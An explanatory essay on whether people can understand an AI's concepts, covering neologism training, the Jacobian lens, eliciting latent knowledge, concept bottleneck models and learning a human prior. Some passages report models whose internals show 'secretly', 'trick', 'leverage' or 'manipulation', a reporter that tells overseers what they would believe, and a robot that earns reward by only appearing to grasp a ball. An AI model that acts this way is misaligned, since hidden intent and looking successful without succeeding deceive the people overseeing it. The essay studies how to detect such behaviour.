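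One objection is that we already have enough words, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but reply that a language without "house" would be hard to use and would have no easy way to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The word "blick" is useful for the same reason, since an English speaker has to define it only once. But somebody still has to supply the definition. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept before they understand it, and they expect a new word to succeed only if people can come to understand the concept from what they already know.

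*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a row of numbers. The researchers added a row for a new word and left everything else in the model fixed. They put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" and adjusted its row until the model's answers resembled a set of examples. The examples for one word were all a single sentence long, and those for another were full of flattery.

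The researchers then asked the model what each new word meant. To check its answer, they replaced the new word in the request with the model's description, or with a synonym it suggested, and measured how much of the effect remained. In the table, 0 is the model's normal behavior and 100 is behavior that matches the training examples.

| What the examples had in common | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
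|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Average of all seven concepts tested | 92 | 83 | 39 |

The model could often describe a word it had learned only from examples. But for the habit of saying "like", which it had learned almost perfectly, its description reproduced only a third of the effect. A model that can use a concept therefore may not be able to explain it.

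A description that passes this check works on a machine but may not work on a person. In an early experiment, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as a request to be brief, but few people would read it that way. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

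Nearly all the concepts in these experiments were human ones that the researchers had chosen in advance. One exception was a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability. The researchers trained it together with words for short answers and for answers containing numbers, and could then ask for different combinations of the three. When they instead gave the model a few examples in the prompt, it generally failed to produce the more probable answers. People could use the new word to ask for answers that met a machine's standard of quality without knowing what that standard was.

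### What a language model is ready to say

Training a new word starts with a concept and looks for a way to express it. Another approach starts with a language model's existing vocabulary and asks which words its internal activity is ready to produce. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for this called the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change in one layer's activity would affect the activity of the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They average the result over later positions in the text and over 1,000 texts:

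J = average of (change in final activity / change in this layer's activity)

Multiplying a layer's activity by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The average picks out words that the activity tends to lead to, whether or not the model uses them in the current text.

When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done" as the model counted. Neither word was in the request or the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and identified a protein's function from its raw sequence. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code. Someone who saw such words could predict bad behavior before seeing any. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an openly available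 model.

When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This is encouraging because complex reasoning is what we most need explained.

But most of the model's features lie outside this set. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. Some of what lies outside is probably routine processing, such as working out a sentence's grammar, which people can't put into words either. The lens can't show whether there are also unfamiliar concepts, because it can only rank existing words. In its basic form, it also handles only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, often a short word or part of one. A concept without a word could appear as several loosely related words or not appear at all.

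Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but what they write can leave out some of the information they use. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" with the lens even when the model's output didn't express those ideas explicitly.

### Does the answer report the facts or our beliefs?

Researchers could train a "reporter", an extra component that interprets a network's activity for them and produces plain-language answers to their questions. AI safety researchers call the problem of getting true answers this way "eliciting latent knowledge".

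Suppose a network monitors a ship's cameras and instruments and predicts what they will show next. We train the reporter to detect whether the hull is leaking, using cases where the crew is sure of the answer. It could become a translator, which finds whatever in the network's model corresponds to a leak and reports that. Or it could become a predictor of people, which predicts what a person looking at the instruments would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the crew is right.

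The translator and the predictor of people disagree when the instruments mislead the crew. Suppose a water gauge is stuck on "dry", but the network has inferred a leak from the way the ship is rolling. The translator reports the leak, while the predictor of people reports no leak. If such a case gets into the training data, the crew will probably have labeled it "no leak", so training will penalize the translator for being right. The predictor of people also fails this section's test of an explanation, because it only tells the crew what they would have believed anyway.

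A preference for short programs can make this worse, and the danger is greatest when the network's concepts are most unlike ours. To use invented figures, suppose the network describes the ship in terms of pressures and stresses that have no simple relation to our concept of a leak, and a program that translates between them takes 50,000 bits. A program that predicts how people read a few gauges might take 20,000 bits, or fewer if the network already models the crew. The Solomonoff prior would then favor the predictor of people by a factor of 2^30,000. If the network instead had a single number for "leak", the translator could be very short, and the prior would favor it.

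Even where the translation theorems guarantee a short translator, it may take far too long to run, and a reporter that has to answer quickly might need a much longer program. Penalizing running time would favor the translator if predicting people's beliefs takes more computation than translating, and the predictor of people if it takes less.

Researchers could also create cases where they know something the crew doesn't, for instance by jamming the gauge themselves. Training on these cases would rule out a reporter that predicts the crew's beliefs, but not one that predicts the beliefs of somebody who knows the gauge is jammed. Better-informed labels limit the problem to harder questions, but there may always be some that no person can check.

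### Correcting for what people believe

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) addresses the related problem that people reward an AI for what they believe it did. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and people gave it positive feedback. Lang and Forré suggest modeling these beliefs explicitly. If we know that a person thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can conclude that they value grasping, not hovering in front of the camera.

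They assume that people judge behavior by adding up features:

feedback = Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (how much the person values it)

The true value of the behavior is calculated the same way, but with the features' actual strengths instead of the believed ones. Suppose the features are "grasped the ball" and "knocked nothing over", and in every video the person believes that both are fully present. If the person gives feedback of 10, we can infer only that the two features' values add up to 10, which could mean 9 and 1 or 1 and 9. If the person also sees a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball but knocked over a cup, and gives it 9, the values must be 9 and 1. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if adding and scaling the combinations of feature strengths the person believes are present can produce every combination that is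 possible in the environment.

Nobody has a complete list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré ask when a different set could stand in for it. They show that a substitute set can represent everything the person's set can if a linear translation turns the substitute features into the person's and agrees with what the person believes about each observation. A linear translation only multiplies features by fixed numbers and adds the results. For example, the network that stores the sum and difference of a double pendulum's angles has a linear translation into the angles, because half the sum plus half the difference gives one angle, and half the sum minus half the difference gives the other.

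Lang and Forré note the similarity to sparse autoencoders, which also use linear maps to get from a model's activity to features people can interpret. They propose building the substitute from the internal features of a large trained model, but haven't tested this. Their conditions are for translating into features a person already has, so they don't provide a way to teach a new one.

### Maps between ontologies

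Translation could also rely on the structure of two models, without using human answers. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) developed a method for an AI to keep its goal when it replaces its model of the world. For example, programmers might define a goal in terms of the movements of atoms, and the AI might later adopt a quantum theory in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects.

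De Blanc considers models with a finite number of states. A map φ assigns each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the states of the old one. The AI can then value a new state by averaging the values of the old states it maps to. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes in the other direction. To choose the maps, de Blanc requires that each model can be used to imitate the other. If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions of what an action will do, then

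φ⁻¹ T₀ φ should be as close as possible to T₁

Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting there, and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting in the new model. The same should hold in reverse, and the two models' predictions of what the AI will observe should match.

De Blanc tested this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A computer search, restarted ten times from random maps, found one that matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the AI kept its goal.

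The example is easy because the AI can see both ends of the corridor. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same inputs and actions, but people and machines often have different senses.

The new middle position has no counterpart in the old model. The map assigns it to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. Translating it into the old model and back returns the middle position only 28 percent of the time. Someone who knew only the four-position model would hear that the AI was at one of the two inner positions and would not learn about the new one. To explain the middle position, we would have to add it to their model.

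## Can an AI be built to share human concepts from the start?

People wouldn't have to learn an AI's unfamiliar concepts if the AI relied on human ones. In the original post, TCB asks whether designers could encode a core human vocabulary in the AI as "some kind of basis of atomic concepts". The AI would then build its more complicated ideas from concepts people already have.

### Which words would go in?

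TCB had the Swadesh list in mind. In the 1950s the linguist Morris Swadesh listed about 200 concepts that he expected every language to have a word for, such as "star", "hand", "water" and "sleep". He later cut the list to 100.

A commenter objected that linguists use the list for a different purpose. They compare its words in two languages to test whether the languages are related, so they need words that rarely change their meaning. Resemblance alone can mislead them. German *haben* and Latin *habere* both mean "have", but the Latin relative of *haben* is *capere*. "Snake", "knee" and "belly" suit this purpose, but the commenter doubted that an AI designer would consider them basic.

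Swadesh did originally choose words available in as many languages as possible, so his list is closer to what TCB wanted than the objection implies. But a concept with a word in every language may not be one that other concepts can be built from. Every language may have a word for "knee" just because everyone has knees. Another commenter added that some words on the list, such as "good" and "because", are so complicated that defining them for an AI would be nearly as hard as making the AI safe.

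The linguist Anna Wierzbicka looked for the building blocks directly. Her theory proposes a set of semantic primes, words that have the same translation in every language and can't be defined in simpler words. *A Survey on Semantic Processing Techniques* (2023) puts their number at 64. They include "someone", "want", "good" and "because". Definitions of all other words use only primes. A simplified definition of "sad" might be "this someone feels something bad because this someone thinks: something bad happened".

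This may be far too few. Mark Lauer's 1995 thesis, *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, criticizes language-processing programs that used small sets of primitives, including one with 70. It accepts that combinations of a finite set could express all meanings, but argues that the set would need at least thousands of members. The thesis was not about Wierzbicka's claims about languages, but an AI's core vocabulary would face the same difficulty. For example, it is hard to see how "someone", "want" and "good" could help distinguish a dog from a wolf.

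TCB also wondered whether languages share concepts because all people have similar experiences or because our brains encode the concepts from birth. If the reason is experience, an AI in the same world might form these concepts without help, but if it is the brain, designers would have to supply them. Linguists haven't settled this. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) says researchers still have to identify which factors are necessary to explain particular features that languages share.

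### How much could a vocabulary change?

For an ideal learner, we can calculate the most that a supplied vocabulary could do. Let V be a string that contains the definitions of all the supplied concepts, and let h be a hypothesis. One way to write h without being given V is to write out V first and then add the shortest program that produces h from V. So, apart from a small overhead,

K(h) ≤ K(V) + K(h|V)

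The vocabulary therefore shortens a hypothesis by at most about K(V) bits, no matter how often the hypothesis uses the concepts, because a learner without V has to define each one only once, as with "blick". Supplying V also can't make a hypothesis noticeably longer, because a program doesn't have to use it. So the odds between two hypotheses can shift by a factor of at most about 2^K(V).

A bare list of words would achieve almost nothing. A hundred short English words take about 2,000 bits to write down, so supplying them saves at most that much, and only in hypotheses that have to spell them. For "hand" to be useful, V needs a program that recognizes hands, and people recognize hands without knowing how.

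Suppose designers could write 100 such programs at 1,000 bits each, which is surely too short for real concepts. The AI is considering two models of what its camera sees. The human-style model uses 90 of the supplied concepts, and the alien model uses none.

| Model | Length without V | Length with V |
|---|---|---|
| Human-style | 150,000 bits | 60,000 bits |
| Alien | 120,000 bits | 120,000 bits |

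Giving the learner the vocabulary shifts its initial preference from the alien model, by 2^30,000 to 1, to the human-style model, by 2^60,000 to 1.

Suppose the alien model's better predictions save an average of 0.01 bits per camera frame. It makes up the 60,000 bits after 6 million frames, which takes less than three days at 25 frames per second. A core vocabulary therefore can't keep an ideal learner to human concepts if other concepts predict even slightly better.

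If the two models always make the same predictions, the human-style model keeps its advantage forever. A vocabulary could settle questions that no observation can, such as whether a chess player who lost her queen wanted to win and made a mistake, or wanted to lose the queen. But V would have to define what counts as a mistake, and Mindermann and Armstrong's examples suggest that this takes a lot of information.

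A real learner also has to find a model before data can favor it, and longer programs take exponentially longer to find. A learner that starts with human concepts may find a good human-style model early and never come across the alien one, so that starting vocabulary might affect a real learner for longer than an ideal one. But further training can overwrite whatever a network starts with, and only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

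### Training on people's descriptions

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases*, used people's own descriptions instead of a fixed list of concepts. They worked with four-by-four boards of red and white tiles. To find out which boards people consider natural, they covered one tile and asked a participant to assume a very simple rule had produced the board and guess the tile's color. The next participant saw the resulting board with a different tile covered, and so on. The researchers also trained a small neural network to predict these choices and had it generate boards in the same way. Its boards resembled the participants' boards in statistics such as the number of red tiles.

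The researchers then trained AI agents to play a game in which the player must uncover all the red tiles on a board while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human-made boards, but a standard agent did better on the machine-made ones, even though it had trained only on human-made boards.

The researchers next had an agent predict, as it played, a numerical summary of how people had described the hidden board. This agent did better than any other agent in the experiment on the human-made boards, but worse than the standard agent on the machine-made ones. Descriptions that only listed the row and column of each red tile didn't have this effect. The benefit apparently came from abstract concepts in people's descriptions, such as "U shape", rather than from language itself.

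Agents also did better on human-made boards than on machine-made ones when they learned to predict a summary of short programs that drew the boards. A system called DreamCoder wrote these programs, which moved a pen around the grid. It could turn a repeated series of steps into a new instruction if this reduced the total length of the instructions and programs, a form of minimum description length. When DreamCoder couldn't add instructions, the difference between the agents' performance on human-made and machine-made boards wasn't statistically significant.

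DreamCoder searched for short programs and arrived at some of the concepts that people use, the opposite of the outcome feared in TCB. But the boards it compressed came from people's choices, so the human concepts were already in its data.

The main drawback of using descriptions is the work of collecting them. Kumar and colleagues needed about 5,000 for 500 tiny boards, and they expect collection to become impractical in larger environments. The program method avoids this work, but someone has to design a suitable starting language for each new kind of problem.

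### Predicting through named concepts

Designers can also require a network to base its answer on human concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two stages. The first estimates a set of named concepts from a picture, and the second uses only those estimates to give an answer. They tested this on grading arthritis from knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 species of bird, with 112 concepts such as wing color.

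| How the network was trained | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Without named concepts | 0.44 | 17.5% |
| Both stages together | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| First stage, then second stage on its estimates | 0.42 | 24.3% |
| Each stage separately | 0.44 | 24.0% |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, probably because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grades. It did reduce accuracy somewhat on the birds.

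A person can also correct such a network in human terms. If the network mistakes a flaw in the x-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can change that estimate and see how the grade changes. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they improved accuracy substantially.

But a model's estimate of a concept may contain information that the concept's name doesn't describe. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The network should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

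The network could do this because its estimates were probabilities. The first stage might give a 9 a 3 percent chance of being a 4, and a 0 only a 0.1 percent chance. Neither is a 4, but the second stage can use the difference to tell them apart. Researchers call this leakage. It happened even though the first stage had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so leakage can occur without training the first stage to pass on the extra information.

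*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding every estimate to yes or no removed the leakage on data designed to reveal it. But *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) says that yes-or-no concepts can still leak, though less. The number of possible combinations grows from four with two concepts to about 5 × 10^33 with 112, which leaves plenty of room for information that none of the concept names describe.

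A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and one scored almost zero. That design predicted the answer directly from the image rather than from the concepts, so its concept estimates contained little extra information. A person who read the concepts would have learned little about how it reached its answer.

### Matching people's sense of similarity

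Training a network on named concepts requires labels for every picture. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead adjusted which things a network represents as similar. They had noticed that image networks handle fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. One network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which can have the same colors and backgrounds.

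The method has three steps:

1. Take a trained network and find a linear transformation of its internal activity that best predicts which of three objects people pick as the odd one out, and how uncertain they are.
2. Use this "teacher" to make the same judgments about a huge number of new pictures, which would be too expensive to show to people.
3. Train other networks to reproduce the teacher's judgments, with a penalty for moving their parameters far from where they started.

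To test the results, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks matched the majority's choice between 36 and 57 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The adjusted networks matched it 66 to 69 percent of the time. Individual people matched it only 62 percent of the time, since one person's answers vary more than the majority's.

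The adjustment also improved the networks' accuracy in 32 of 40 tests that required them to learn new categories from a single example of each. The adjusted networks made fewer mistakes on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

Muttenthaler and colleagues note that their method ignores the context in which people compare objects. They also caution that people from different cultures may judge similarity differently, and that human judgment has flaws a machine shouldn't necessarily copy. And similarity is only part of a concept. A network could group lizards with other animals and still identify a lizard by a texture that people never notice.

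### Learning a human prior

All these methods give a network some human concepts or judgments but leave it to generalize in its own way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed replacing the network's prior with a person's. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the aim as getting the answers a person would give after learning from all the model's training data.

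For example, suppose ships with red hulls have often sunk because the one company that painted its ships red also neglected repairs. A network trained on these records might predict danger from hull color alone. It would then wrongly classify a new fleet of well-maintained red ships as dangerous.

Christiano's method searches for a set of notes, Z, that would help a person make predictions. It chooses the notes that maximize

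log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the notes Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts the notes would assign to the correct answer y for case x. This is minimum description length with human plausibility in place of program length.

The notes "red paint weakens hulls" and "this company neglected repairs" might fit the old records equally well. If a person gives the first a one-in-a-million chance of being true and the second a one-in-a-hundred chance, the method gives the second 10,000 times as much weight. People then use the chosen notes to make predictions for a sample of the new ships, and a network learns to imitate those predictions for the rest. The network only has to generalize from some new ships to others like them. People have already used the notes to make the harder step from the old ships to the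 new ones.

However, finding good notes may be much harder than ordinary training. Christiano came to think that the notes might have to be about as large as the network they replace, which is too large for anyone to read. He hoped that AI systems could help people judge the notes piece by piece, but that relies on other unproven methods. People's priors may also be poor, since even simple claims about the world can be hard to assess without scientific evidence. The explanation describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

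*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a more modest approach that already works on small problems. Its system considers hypotheses written in English, translates them into Python code, and checks them against examples. The researchers adjusted the system's prior over these hypotheses to fit people's judgments. They treat natural language as a large source of human concepts, although they doubt that people think in it.

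### Does human text already do the job?

Today's language models train on far more human description than Kumar and colleagues could have collected, so they may have absorbed much of our vocabulary, including abstract words that no one knows how to define for a machine.

But text training doesn't seem to produce a fully human sense of similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues also gave their odd-one-out test to Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google models that handle both text and images. Both did about as well as the better unadjusted image networks, or slightly better, but much worse than the adjusted ones. Newer models have replaced both, and a test with pictures may not show everything a model has learned from text.

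Developers usually follow text training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. No one seems to have directly tested whether this preserves human concepts. A fairly simple test could be to give a model the same odd-one-out questions before and after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning may cause some drift because it rewards a concept only if it helps the model succeed, regardless of whether people share it. AlphaZero learned entirely this way and acquired both familiar chess concepts and apparently unfamiliar ones. Further training can also damage what a network has already learned, as Internò and colleagues found when they retrained the orbit network. Developers often limit drift by penalizing a model for outputs that differ too much from its earlier ones. This should help it keep using words in familiar ways, but the reasoning behind them could still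 change.

### What would it cost to keep to our concepts?

The main objection to building in human concepts is that a system restricted to them would perform worse or would do its real reasoning outside them. The bird experiments suggest that the loss in accuracy depends on how complete the concepts are. With 112 concepts, the best restricted network misidentified only 2.4 percent more of the birds than an unrestricted one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested networks given only 22 concepts. A network with little leakage identified 48 percent of the birds correctly, while one that could also use 500 unlabeled numbers identified 73 percent.

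Designers rarely know in advance every concept a task needs, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that they should allow some leakage and control it. His method trains the network to give the right answer when a person has supplied the correct value of every named concept. This pushes the network to use those values and to put only the missing information in the unlabeled numbers.

This worked well by the usual measures. Correcting a concept improved the network's answers. On average, 4.3 of the low-leakage network's five most important concepts for each species were also among the leaky network's five most important inputs. Two low-leakage networks with different random starting points shared about 4.5. Without the special training, the leaky network shared only 2.0 with the low-leakage one.

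Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate network is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate network. That seems right for identifying birds, but it is less reassuring for checking a powerful AI's reasons, because the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy come from information that the named concepts don't describe. He accepts that leakage might help a network rely on misleading patterns in its data, but considers this a general problem with neural networks and doesn't try to address it.

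Another reply is that human concepts can improve performance, as they did in most of the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues. But people had defined the categories in those tests, so a human sense of similarity was likely to help. In the tile game, the agent trained on people's descriptions got worse at boards that people hadn't made. Human concepts may also hinder an AI in fields such as particle physics, where everyday categories are a poor guide and an AI's discoveries might be especially valuable.

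Letting people add concepts to the vocabulary would reduce this conflict. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest treating leakage as a warning that a concept is missing. If a network does much better with probabilities than with yes-or-no answers, experts could look for what extra information the probabilities carry and add a concept for it. This would work when an expert can recognize the missing concept, but otherwise people would first have to learn it from the machine.
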